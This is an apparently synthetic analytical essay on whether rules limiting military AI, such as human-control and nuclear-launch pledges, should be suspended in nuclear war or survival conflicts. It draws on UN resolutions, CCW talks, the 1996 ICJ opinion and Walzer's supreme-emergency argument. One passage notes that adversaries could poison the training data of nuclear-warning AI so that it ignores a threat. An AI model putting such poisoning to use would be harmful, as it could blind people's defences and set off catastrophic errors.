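# Should rules on military AI exempt nuclear war and other extreme conflicts?

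## What an exemption for nuclear war would mean

Military AI norms are rules on how far armed forces may let artificial intelligence select targets, recommend attacks or act without human approval. They are set out in treaties, political declarations, national directives and AI companies' contracts. It is an open question whether they should still apply in a general nuclear war, in which nuclear-armed states use large parts of their arsenals against each other. The same question arises for any extreme conflict, meaning a war in which a state believes its survival is at stake, with or without nuclear weapons.

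A conflict exemption is a clause, or even an unwritten understanding, that frees a state from a rule on military AI for a whole class of war. Suppose a state has promised that none of its machines will attack a person unless a human being has approved the attack, and its satellites and radars then show what looks like several hundred incoming missiles. The promise would still allow interceptors to pick out and shoot down warheads by themselves, because a missile is not a person. It would also allow the head of government to order a nuclear reply, because a human being gives that order. But it would rule out, for example, drones that circle over enemy garrisons and attack any soldier they detect, or a computer that would fire the nuclear reply by itself if nobody in the capital answered. The government might want an exemption so that it could use such systems.

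The case is invented, but negotiators could still write such a clause. A group of governmental experts has been drafting rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. The group's chair reported, in a United Nations transcript, that it adopted its text by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that the treaty's review conference in November gave the group two more years and left open whether the result will be legally binding.

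### The rules at issue

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Limits on such weapons are the most familiar military AI norms, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed one of the strictest. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would ban, "in all circumstances", autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact.

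AI can also be used earlier, to recommend targets that an officer then approves. Rules on AI in targeting therefore depend on how much control that approval gives the officer. The usual standard is human control, meaning that a person with enough time and information to judge either makes the decision to use force or can stop it. The Blueprint for Action, a non-binding text that more than 60 countries endorsed at a 2024 summit on military AI, calls for human judgement and control over the use of force. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, discuss it alongside other recent state-led initiatives.

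In a separate norm on nuclear launch, France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed in 2022 to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the launch order to the analysis a leader relies on.

The remaining rules cover testing and accountability. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and it obliges those who authorise or operate a weapon to follow the law of war. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The 2023 wording may since have been replaced, but it still shows how such rules can be drafted. An exemption from testing would differ from the others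 because most testing happens in peacetime and a war cannot undo it. The exemption would allow militaries to rush weapons into use before testing was finished.

Companies write norms too, though theirs may be abandoned sooner. Meta's published terms forbid using its Llama models for military and nuclear purposes, yet Meta has let defence partners work under looser terms (Erskine and Miller, 2026, *Computer says, “war”*). The White House has told agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on.

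### How a rule can be scoped

Written as a rule, the promise from the opening case would prohibit states from using a weapon that selects and attacks people unless a person approves the attack. A drafter can set the rule's scope in at least six ways.

| Scope | How the sample rule reads | Effect once the warning comes |
|---|---|---|
| All wars | "In no circumstances may a state use a weapon that selects and attacks people unless a person approves the attack." | The rule binds as it did the day before. |
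| Conflict exemption | The sample rule, plus: "This rule does not apply in a general nuclear war." | The rule lapses for every weapon and every front, once somebody decides that the war qualifies. |
| Task exemption | The sample rule, plus: "This rule does not apply to the close defence of a base or ship under attack." | Guns around the base may fire by themselves; drones over enemy garrisons may not. |
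| Waiver | The sample rule, plus: "The defence minister may permit a departure in a particular case." | The rule binds until the minister signs, and then yields for that case alone. |
| Derogation | The sample rule, plus: "A state may suspend this rule by public notice while an emergency threatens its survival, but never so as to attack civilians or soldiers who surrender." | The state may suspend most of the rule; a core stays in force. |
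| Gravest use only | "No state may launch a nuclear weapon unless a person decides to launch it." | The launch stays with people. Other weapons fall outside the rule. |

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but it contains both a task exemption and a waiver. The exemption covers some systems, including supervised defences that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on bases and crewed vessels, provided that they fire at objects. For other weapons, the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", according to a primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. Both provisions lift only the senior review, so the law of war and the duty to design weapons for human judgement still apply. Congress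 now also requires notice of each waiver, with its reasons and likely duration, within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, but a nuclear war could be over by then.

Derogation comes from human rights law. The European Convention on Human Rights, for instance, lets a government suspend some duties in a war or emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but never the ban on torture.

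The norm on nuclear launch applies in exactly the situation where the exemption would lift every rule. A clause that exempted general nuclear war from all military AI norms would, on a plain reading, exempt the launch decision as well, so a government that wanted both the exemption and the launch norm would have to draft the clause carefully.

Governments can also relax a rule without an exemption clause if the rule's wording is flexible enough. The Department of Defense asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the CCW's expert group, calls for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. A government under missile attack could argue that very little judgement is appropriate in that context, and so claim to be obeying the rule. The draft does use the words "in all circumstances", but it applies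 them to weapons that cannot comply with the existing law of war, whose use is already unlawful. It also leaves room to exclude certain types of system later. Such a flexible standard may have much of the effect of an exemption without anyone having to defend one in public.

### From warning to launch

Understanding what an exemption for nuclear war would permit requires knowing what happens in the first minutes of such a war. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people that a state relies on to detect a nuclear attack and to decide on and order nuclear use. Details differ between countries and many are secret, but the outline is well known.

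The first step in responding to a nuclear attack is detecting it. Satellites with infrared sensors register the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars pick up the missiles some minutes later. AI could separate real launches from sunlight, fires and other clutter, and combine data from many sensors. Days before a launch, it could search satellite images for signs that an adversary was preparing its forces.

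Officers on duty then assess whether the signal is real, how many missiles there are, and where they will land. American practice is to look for agreement between sensors that work on different physical principles, so that one fault cannot affect both. Software could classify the attack and attach a probability to the result. Su and colleagues warn that operators may trust an AI system's output too much or too little, and that a nuclear response could follow if the output concerns an incoming attack. Erskine and Miller add that people tend to defer to computers, and more so when a system writes fluent prose and seems to reason.

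If the warning still seems credible after assessment, senior officers bring it to whoever may authorise a reply. In the United States, only the president can do so; other nuclear-armed states have other arrangements. The leader can choose among prepared strikes or wait, and may have only minutes before the first warheads arrive. An AI system could draw up options, estimate losses and predict what the enemy would do next. Erskine and Miller call such tools decision-support systems, which leave the final decision to a human, and distinguish them from automated self-defence, in which a machine itself takes the action that starts or responds to a war. The distinction is clear in principle but less so when a leader has four minutes, one recommended option and no independent way to check it.

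In the last step, the order, the leader proves his or her identity, staff transmit a coded message, and crews in silos, submarines and aircraft check the codes and launch. AI could find a path for the message through damaged networks, assign new targets or guide the missile in flight. In principle, a program that fires when the sensors show certain readings could also replace the whole chain. Such a program would be the clearest violation of the norm on nuclear launch.

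Conventional forces keep operating during a nuclear war. Interceptors engage incoming missiles, and aircraft and drones may attack launchers that have not yet fired. Su and colleagues warn that AI which helps conventional weapons find mobile nuclear launchers could make a state fear for its deterrent and tempt it to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis. Limits on conventional systems may therefore matter most before a nuclear war begins.

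Anyone drafting a conflict exemption must say at which step in this sequence the war starts. If it starts when the first warhead explodes, the exemption comes too late for the decisions its supporters care about. If it starts with the warning, software that misreads a sensor could help trigger the exemption and release other software from human control.

### The law that applies in any case

Exempting a conflict from a military AI norm would not exempt it from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on conduct in war. IHL places three main duties on attackers. Distinction means telling civilians from combatants and directing attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with their military advantage. Precaution means taking feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking a target or choosing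 another weapon. IHL also protects the wounded and those who surrender, which is one reason the ICRC doubts that a machine can lawfully find and attack people in realistic combat. The duties fall on states, warring parties and individuals, never on machines. They apply to both sides, whoever started the war, because a separate body of law, centred on the United Nations Charter, governs the right to go to war.

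Nuclear weapons are hard to fit into this scheme. The ICRC has called it "extremely doubtful" that they could be used in accordance with IHL, and Su and colleagues infer that a rule which only demands compliance with IHL might be redundant for nuclear forces. That seems right for such rules, but it does not extend to rules about who decides. A state could break IHL by human order or by automatic launch, and the norm on nuclear launch prohibits only the automatic launch.

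### Three positions

One position is that military AI rules should lapse in a general nuclear war, and perhaps in other extreme conflicts, because no state should have to accept its own destruction to comply with a rule about machines. The opposite position is that the rules should apply in every war, since a machine's errors do the most harm in the gravest wars. A third is that the rules should apply in every war but exempt particular tasks, such as shooting down missiles.

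Few authors defend the full exemption outright, so much of the case for it has to be pieced together from law, state practice and just war theory. The most important source is Michael Walzer's idea of a supreme emergency, an imminent and catastrophic threat that he argues can override even the ban on attacking civilians.

People who hold these positions disagree about values, but also about three questions of fact. The first is whether states follow any rules of war when their survival is at stake. If they never do, a rule for all wars would add little protection in such conflicts, so an exemption would give up little. The second is whether governments would stretch an exemption to cover lesser wars than those it was written for. The third is whether nuclear war requires decisions faster than people can make them. If it does not, the exemption loses its main military justification.

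## How existing rules on military AI treat nuclear weapons

Several nuclear powers have insisted that general rules on warfare do not apply to their nuclear weapons. On AI, though, some of the same governments have gone further for nuclear weapons than for other uses of force, promising that a human will decide whether to launch them.

Neither practice is a conflict exemption. A state that keeps nuclear weapons out of a rule exempts one kind of weapon in every war, and the rule still covers everything else the state fights with. In the earlier example of a government that sees several hundred missiles approaching, a promise about machines that left out nuclear weapons would not stop it from automating the nuclear reply, but a person would still have to approve each attack by the drones over enemy garrisons. A conflict exemption would remove that requirement too. Nuclear practice is therefore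 an awkward precedent for exempting nuclear war, because governments have usually limited their rules by type of weapon and hardly ever by type of war.

### The nuclear understandings of 1977

The main legal precedent is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It sets out distinction, proportionality and precaution in more detail than earlier treaties did, and it adds new rules. One forbids attacks on civilians as reprisals, meaning unlawful acts intended to make an enemy stop breaking the law. Another forbids methods of warfare that cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. Both were a problem for nuclear powers. A state that threatened to destroy an enemy's cities if it lost its own was threatening something very like a reprisal against civilians, and a large nuclear strike could easily cause the forbidden environmental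 damage.

The ICRC, which prepared the first drafts of the Protocol, tried to keep nuclear weapons out of the negotiations by announcing that it did not intend to address nuclear, biological or chemical warfare. Some governments still wanted this on record. The United States, which has never ratified the Protocol, declared when it signed in 1977 its understanding that the Protocol's rules "do not regulate or prohibit the use of nuclear weapons". Britain made a nearly identical declaration when it signed, and repeated the substance when it ratified in 1998. France, which joined in 2001, took the same position, as did several NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own, including Germany, Italy and Canada. China and the Soviet Union joined without any nuclear declaration, so the practice is Western and not common to all nuclear powers.

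The declarations exempt nuclear weapons from fewer rules than they seem to. Britain's 1998 declaration exempts them only from the rules that the Protocol "introduced" and does not affect other law. Distinction and proportionality are older than the Protocol, and the International Court of Justice confirmed in 1996 that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons.

American policy accepts that the older laws of war apply to nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's *Report on Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States*, sent to Congress in June 2013, requires nuclear plans to be "consistent with the fundamental principles of the Law of Armed Conflict" and gives distinction and proportionality as examples. An American officer planning a nuclear strike on a missile base near a town must therefore consider whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the value of destroying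 the base. On the American view, the officer need not consider whether the strike would meet the Protocol's standard on the environment. The 2013 guidance is compatible with the 1977 understanding because the guidance concerns the old rules and the understanding concerns the new ones.

Neither suspends the law for conventional weapons once a nuclear war has begun. An army that shells a town during a nuclear exchange owes the town's civilians the same duties as it did before the exchange. Britain came closer to a conflict exemption in a separate 1998 declaration on reprisals. If an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, Britain would consider itself entitled to take measures that the Protocol otherwise forbids, but only to make the enemy stop, after a warning, and on a decision at the highest level of government. Even this reservation works more like a waiver than an exemption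 for a whole class of war, because it depends on what the enemy has done, whatever the size of the war, and requires a political decision each time.

A government that joined a future treaty on autonomous weapons could attach a sentence, modelled on the understandings of 1977, saying that the treaty does not apply to nuclear weapons. Such a sentence might exempt a future version of Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered underwater system that Russia designed to carry a nuclear warhead. In November 2025 the American delegate complained about Russian tests of Poseidon, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the General Assembly's disarmament committee. If a later version chose for itself which harbour to destroy, a ban on machines that select and attack people without approval would presumably cover it, but Russia could cite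 the attached sentence and say that the ban did not apply. The treaty would still cover any uncrewed Russian submarines with ordinary torpedoes, even in a nuclear war.

### The clause that disappeared

Texts on military AI have been inconsistent about whether to mention nuclear weapons. In February 2023 the US State Department published a draft of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of non-binding practices that it invited other countries to endorse. One paragraph repeated the commitment on nuclear launch that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made in 2022, so any state that endorsed the draft would have endorsed that commitment too. The State Department removed the paragraph from the revised version it issued in November 2023, which more than 50 states have since endorsed.

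The final declaration gives no reason for the change. The paragraph may have seemed pointless to the many endorsing states that have no nuclear weapons, or Washington may have dropped it to attract more of them, but both explanations are guesses. The deletion is weak evidence that the United States wanted fewer limits on its own arsenal, because Washington later supported the same idea twice in 2024, at a summit in Seoul and in a joint statement with China.

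The final declaration does not exclude nuclear weapons either. It calls for senior officials to oversee military AI with "high-consequence applications", and for armed forces to be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Software that assesses a missile warning would seem to fall under both provisions. But the declaration no longer contains the specific demand that people stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An officer could carefully oversee the development of an automatic launch system and install an off switch, which would satisfy the general provisions but violate the deleted one. The declaration also has no clause suspending its practices in a large war, but because it is not binding, a state could ignore it without such a clause.

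The nuclear commitment returned in the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), the second in a series that began in The Hague in February 2023. The Blueprint calls human control especially crucial for nuclear decisions, using the wording that the Political Declaration had dropped. It adds that this does not prejudice the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The addition addresses a worry common among states without such weapons, that rules for handling them safely might make them seem acceptable.

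The United States was among the Blueprint's 60-odd signatories. China was not, although it had supported the first summit's declaration. Support fell at the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an opinion piece by Volpi Hiebert for a Canadian think tank, reports that only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the summit's Pathways to Action. China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused.

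Volpi Hiebert writes that the Spanish text drew on a September 2025 report by a commission of experts that wanted to bar AI from ever being able to authorise a nuclear strike. The United States refused to sign the text, but the text is long, so the refusal doesn't show that it rejects this recommendation. The refusal fits a wider American opposition to international rules on AI, which also shows in US votes at the United Nations.

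### What the launch pledges cover

Governments have also made pledges about nuclear launch outside these multilateral texts, and some of these pledges say explicitly when they apply. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" "in all cases" for actions critical to the president's decisions to start and to end nuclear use. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy said that human political control of British nuclear weapons would continue "at all times", however the country used AI. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Peru on 16 November 2024, so China shares the American and British position at least on that decision.

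India has since taken a similar position. Its delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 19 October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

| Pledge | What people must control | When |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | No exception stated |
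| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start and end nuclear use | "In all cases" |
| British defence AI strategy, 2022 | Political control of the weapons | "At all times" |
| China and United States, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No exception stated |
| India, 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No exception stated |

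A state would launch nuclear weapons only in a grave conflict, so a pledge to keep humans in control of launches would promise almost nothing if it lapsed in such conflicts. An exception for grave conflicts is therefore hard to reconcile even with pledges that don't mention exceptions. As written, the British and American texts of 2022 leave no room for one.

The pledges differ more in how much of the process they cover. Suppose software mistakes a cluster of satellite launches for an attack, reports near-certainty, and presents a single recommended strike to a president who has four minutes to respond. The president approves it. On a literal reading, the 2024 pledge has been kept, because a human made the decision. The 2022 pledge is harder to satisfy, because nobody had effective control over the analysis, which was critical to informing the decision. The 2022 pledge also covers "executing"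 the decision, which matters after the order is given. If a missile fails in its silo and software assigns its target to another missile, the president may have decided to use nuclear weapons without deciding on that particular launch.

A government could also claim to meet a pledge through a decision made in advance. In peacetime, its leader might switch on a system that launches nuclear weapons if sensors detect nuclear explosions and the capital stops responding, then argue that a human made the decision by switching it on. The 2024 wording does not clearly rule this out. The 2022 wording makes the argument harder, because the machine would carry out every later step without human involvement, but it sets no limit on how long before the launch the human decision can be made. A state that wanted automatic retaliation in a nuclear war might therefore interpret the narrower 2024 pledge as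 allowing it, without claiming an exemption.

There are technical reasons for treating these systems more strictly than others, some of which Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani describe in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Designers have little data for training or testing AI for nuclear command, so a system that does well in simulations may still struggle in real operations. An adversary could also tamper with the training data so that the software ignores a particular threat, and this might stay hidden until a crisis. Both problems would be worst in the war that an exemption is supposed to cover. An armed force may have no chance to learn from a false nuclear warning the way it can correct a faulty drone after its first missions.

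### Resolution 80/23

Mexico tried to turn the pledges of a few states into an expectation for all of them. It circulated a draft resolution in July 2025 and presented it on 30 October to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), the Mexican delegate said the text would create no new mechanism or process and would cost the UN nothing. The General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December.

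The Assembly's main demand is that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. This covers the software that filters sensor data and the networks that carry the order, as well as the decision to launch. The Assembly also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asks states to inform other governments of these measures voluntarily, "without prejudice to national security".

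That last phrase is the only security exception in the resolution's operative paragraphs, and it concerns what states disclose. It does not allow them to give up human control in an emergency. The resolution's central demand applies until nuclear weapons are eliminated, with no other limit. Of the texts on AI and nuclear weapons that states have put to a vote, this one most clearly rejects an exemption for nuclear war, although it does not use the word "exemption".

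The demand is broad but imprecise. An officer who can switch off a warning program has some control over it, and so does an officer who checks its output against raw radar data, but they have very different chances of catching a mistake. Switzerland voted in favour but made a related complaint. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the text failed to address what is special about human control in the nuclear field and did not set out concretely enough how later work should proceed. Egypt, another supporter, regretted that Mexico had made the original draft much less ambitious in search of agreement, only for the nuclear-weapon states to reject it anyway.

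The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No state with nuclear weapons voted for it, although the text takes note, without criticism, of pledges that four of them had made. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, all nuclear-armed, voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

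States that withheld support for the resolution gave several reasons. RSIS reports that Russia thought it was too early for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command and control, and China gave similar reasons. Pakistan thought the resolution did not account for nuclear risks from AI outside command and control, or for differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and how much they publish about them. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but relies on American protection, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

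The objection about benefits has some merit. AI that recognised a false alarm sooner would give a leader more time, and Switzerland also thought the text could have included more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. But the central demand allows such a system as long as people control and oversee it, which France and the United Kingdom say they already do. The benefits of AI may justify a different preamble, but they are a poor reason to reject the demand.

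No government is reported to have justified its vote by claiming that a state may let a machine launch nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake. Anyone who cites the votes as support for exempting extreme conflicts would have to assume that governments had an unstated motive. This is possible, since few governments would announce a plan for automatic launch. But the votes could also have a simpler explanation, which is that nuclear-armed states dislike having other countries write rules for their arsenals. RSIS suggests something close to this when it says that the opponents wanted to guard against new expectations, even from a non-binding resolution.

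Another vote supports the simpler explanation, at least for Britain and France. Alongside the nuclear resolution, the Assembly adopted a general one on AI in the military domain, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained. They were willing to discuss military AI in general, but they opposed the resolution on nuclear command even though they had already accepted its main principle.

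The United States opposed both resolutions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) notes that it had supported a similar general resolution in 2024. A year later, its delegation warned that the general resolution could lead towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. That objection would apply equally to a rule on supply trucks and a rule on missiles, so it doesn't show which wars the United States would like to exempt.

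The general resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first UN-sponsored gathering on military AI. The nuclear resolution led to no comparable meeting, but it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. Mexico continued its campaign there. Its foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said in early November that humans must always take part in a decision to use weapons of mass destruction (La Razón, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, 2026).

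It is unclear whether the Assembly voted on a follow-up to the nuclear resolution that autumn and, if it did, what the result was. India did at least publicly endorse the principle of human decision in an October 2026 statement, a year after abstaining on the resolution.

States that reject nuclear weapons have also taken up the demand. At a conference in December 2026, 75 members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on the countries that own them to keep them under full human control, as ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reports. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. The demand requires little of governments that own no such weapons, but it shows that the launch rule has support even among those that consider every launch unlawful.

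### The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Because the convention deals with conventional weapons, it would be an odd place for a rule on nuclear launch, and the governments that want such a rule have mostly pursued it elsewhere. A new instrument under the convention could still matter a great deal in a nuclear war, since it would govern the autonomous drones, ships and ground robots that fight alongside the nuclear forces.

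Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, there was broad support for starting negotiations. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that on 29 October, 163 countries voted in the First Committee for a resolution urging the parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and nine countries abstained. A Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees had already proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

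The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without a binding treaty. It gave the expert group a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take. The United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said afterwards that a binding protocol remains possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The conference president explained that the parties agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. The ICRC regretted what it called a missed opportunity.

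Neither Anews nor Løvold mentions a provision on nuclear weapons or an exception for wars of survival in describing the experts' work, though omission from news reports is weak evidence of what a legal text contains. The public dispute, however, was about whether new rules should bind states at all, and the president said the coming work would address which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. That framing makes exceptions for particular weapons, such as missile interceptors, more likely than exceptions for particular wars.

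Exceptions for certain wars could still come up in the next two years. The parties to the convention decide by consensus, which, as Løvold notes, gives any determined state a veto in practice. A government that wanted its autonomous weapons free of restrictions in a nuclear war could refuse to agree to a protocol without a clause saying so. It would then have to defend the clause openly, and any other party could block it in turn. It might find it easier to accept the text and, on joining, attach an understanding of how it reads the treaty, as the Western powers did with Additional Protocol I. The other parties could dispute that reading, but the government would not need their agreement to attach it.

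## The case for exempting wars of national survival

A government that asked the Geneva talks to exempt nuclear war could make four arguments. The first is that a state may do almost anything to survive. The second is that a rule everyone expects to fail weakens the rules around it. The third is that nuclear powers will refuse an agreement that binds them when they are in the most danger, and the fourth is that a badly supervised drone adds little harm while cities are burning. Philosophers and judges have published versions of the first argument, though they were writing about bombing and nuclear weapons. The other three are reconstructed from older debates, and the people whose premises they use never proposed an exemption from rules on military AI.

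### Survival

The Pentagon has already made the survival argument to an AI company. According to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, put a hypothetical case to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in early December 2025. Michael asked whether Anthropic's ban on using its technology with autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse help if its models could stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a company spokesperson called that account "patently false" and said Anthropic had agreed to the use of its model Claude for missile defence.

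A clause on missile defence would settle Michael's question whatever Amodei said, but such a clause is a task exemption. The case for a conflict exemption needs a danger so great that it frees a state from the rules on every weapon. Walzer gives the best-known account of such a danger in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He calls it a "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Winston Churchill, and sets two tests. The danger must be imminent, and it must be horrifying in kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. An imminent defeat that would bring only a heavy indemnity does not qualify, nor does a massacre that might happen in ten years. *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, a commentary on Walzer, lists a further condition, that the state is the victim of aggression.

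Walzer's example is Britain after the fall of France in 1940. For two years Hitler's armies won everywhere, and Britain could attack Germany only with bombers. A 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. Since crews could reliably hit nothing smaller than a fairly large city, Britain had to bomb cities or give up its air offensive. Walzer thinks its leaders were right to bomb cities while a Nazi victory seemed close and they saw no other way to prevent it. By July 1942, as Churchill acknowledged, Soviet and American strength had given Britain other options. British bombing killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and Walzer holds that the great majority of the civilians died after the emergency had passed.

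Applied to military AI, the argument would run as follows:

1. Walzer argues that a government may override even the ban on killing civilians if its people face imminent massacre or enslavement and it has no other way to save them.
2. A rule that a person must approve each attack protects something less basic than a civilian's life, so whatever overrides the ban on killing civilians also overrides this rule.
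3. A general nuclear war puts a people in that kind of danger.
4. In such a war, a state may be unable to save its people without weapons that attack on their own.
5. A rule should not forbid what a government may rightly do, so the rule should exempt such wars.

It is easy to accept that a general nuclear war is dangerous enough to justify an exemption. Many other extreme conflicts are not, because the government stands to lose only a province or its own hold on power, even though it may believe that the country's survival is at stake.

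The claim that autonomous attack may be the only way to save a people is much harder to support. In the earlier case, a government sees several hundred missiles approaching. Its interceptors may already fire by themselves, and drones that hunt soldiers in their garrisons won't stop warheads in flight. The drones might kill crews preparing a second salvo, but a defender of the exemption would have to show that those crews would launch before a person could approve the drone attack.

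### What the World Court left open

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) reports that the judges agreed unanimously that any use must be compatible with humanitarian law. The Court held that using nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to that law. But it could not "conclude definitively" whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, "in which the very survival of a State would be at stake".

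Seven judges voted for this last paragraph and seven against, and President Bedjaoui's casting vote carried it. The seven opponents had different reasons. Judge Guillaume thought the Court should have said explicitly that a state may use nuclear weapons as its last means of survival. Judges Weeramantry and Koroma thought any use of nuclear weapons was unlawful, and Judge Oda thought the Court should have declined to give an opinion.

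Guillaume argued that the Court had in effect granted a permission, because states remain free to act where the law gives no guidance. Bedjaoui, whose vote decided the opinion, rejected that reading. He wrote that the Court had recorded a legal uncertainty, which nobody should take as opening the way to lawful use. He added that even a state fighting for survival cannot release itself from the basic norms of humanitarian law.

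Koroma's dissent bears most directly on an exemption. He objected that the Assembly had asked about the weapons, but the Court had answered in terms of the survival of the state. That answer let the states most inclined to use nuclear weapons judge whether they could do so lawfully. In his view the law was ample and precise, and any use of nuclear weapons would break it because they cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. A conflict exemption would also let states judge their own conduct, since the government that wanted to release its drones would be the one to declare that its survival was at stake.

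Judge Fleischhauer, who voted with the majority, gives the best legal support for the survival argument. He saw the right of self-defence and humanitarian law as principles of equal rank, and argued that ruling out nuclear weapons completely would severely curtail self-defence for a state facing a deadly threat. He concluded that they could remain a justified last resort, though within an "extremely narrow" margin. His reasoning is harder to extend to AI, because a rule that a person must approve each attack lets a state keep its weapons, and so curtails self-defence much less than a ban on them would.

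### Why a nation might do what a person may not

The main philosophical objection to Walzer is that the people in the bombed cities had done nothing to lose their protection. A person cornered by a murderer may fight the murderer but may not kill a bystander to escape. If one person may not do this, it is unclear why several million people acting through a government may. Primoratz explains in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* that some just war theorists regard civilian immunity as absolute for this kind of reason, while others allow exceptions in extreme cases.

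Walzer raises the problem himself and considers whether the answer is arithmetic, with a few dying so that many may live. He doubts it, because large nations would then have a wider licence to kill than small ones. He replies that people can live in a world where murders happen, but a world where entire peoples are enslaved or massacred is "literally unbearable". He admits he is not sure he can fully explain the difference. He also insists that the victims keep their rights, and that the leader who orders the bombing overrides those rights, does wrong, and has to live with the guilt.

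The reply narrows the dispute, since Walzer and his critics now agree that the bombing wrongs its victims. But it gives no real reason why a nation's death should justify what a person's death does not, and it is unlikely to persuade readers who don't already share Walzer's conviction. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Jeremy Waldron considers the further problem of whether an enemy could invoke the doctrine too. In a general nuclear war, both governments could truthfully say that their people faced massacre, so an exemption for the defender would free both sides from the rules.

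A defender of the exemption can fairly answer that the objection is about killing civilians, while drones over a garrison attack soldiers. Even someone who thinks civilian immunity is absolute could therefore accept an AI exemption. The more serious problem with the survival argument is its assumption that a rule should not forbid what a government may rightly do.

### An excuse and a permission

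A permission makes an act lawful in advance, while an excuse leaves the act unlawful but reduces or removes the blame of the person who did it, because of the pressure they were under. If a man drives through a red light with a dying passenger and a magistrate lets him off, the magistrate has excused him. A law that let drivers ignore traffic lights whenever they believed a passenger was dying would be a permission, and it would change how people drive before any case reached court.

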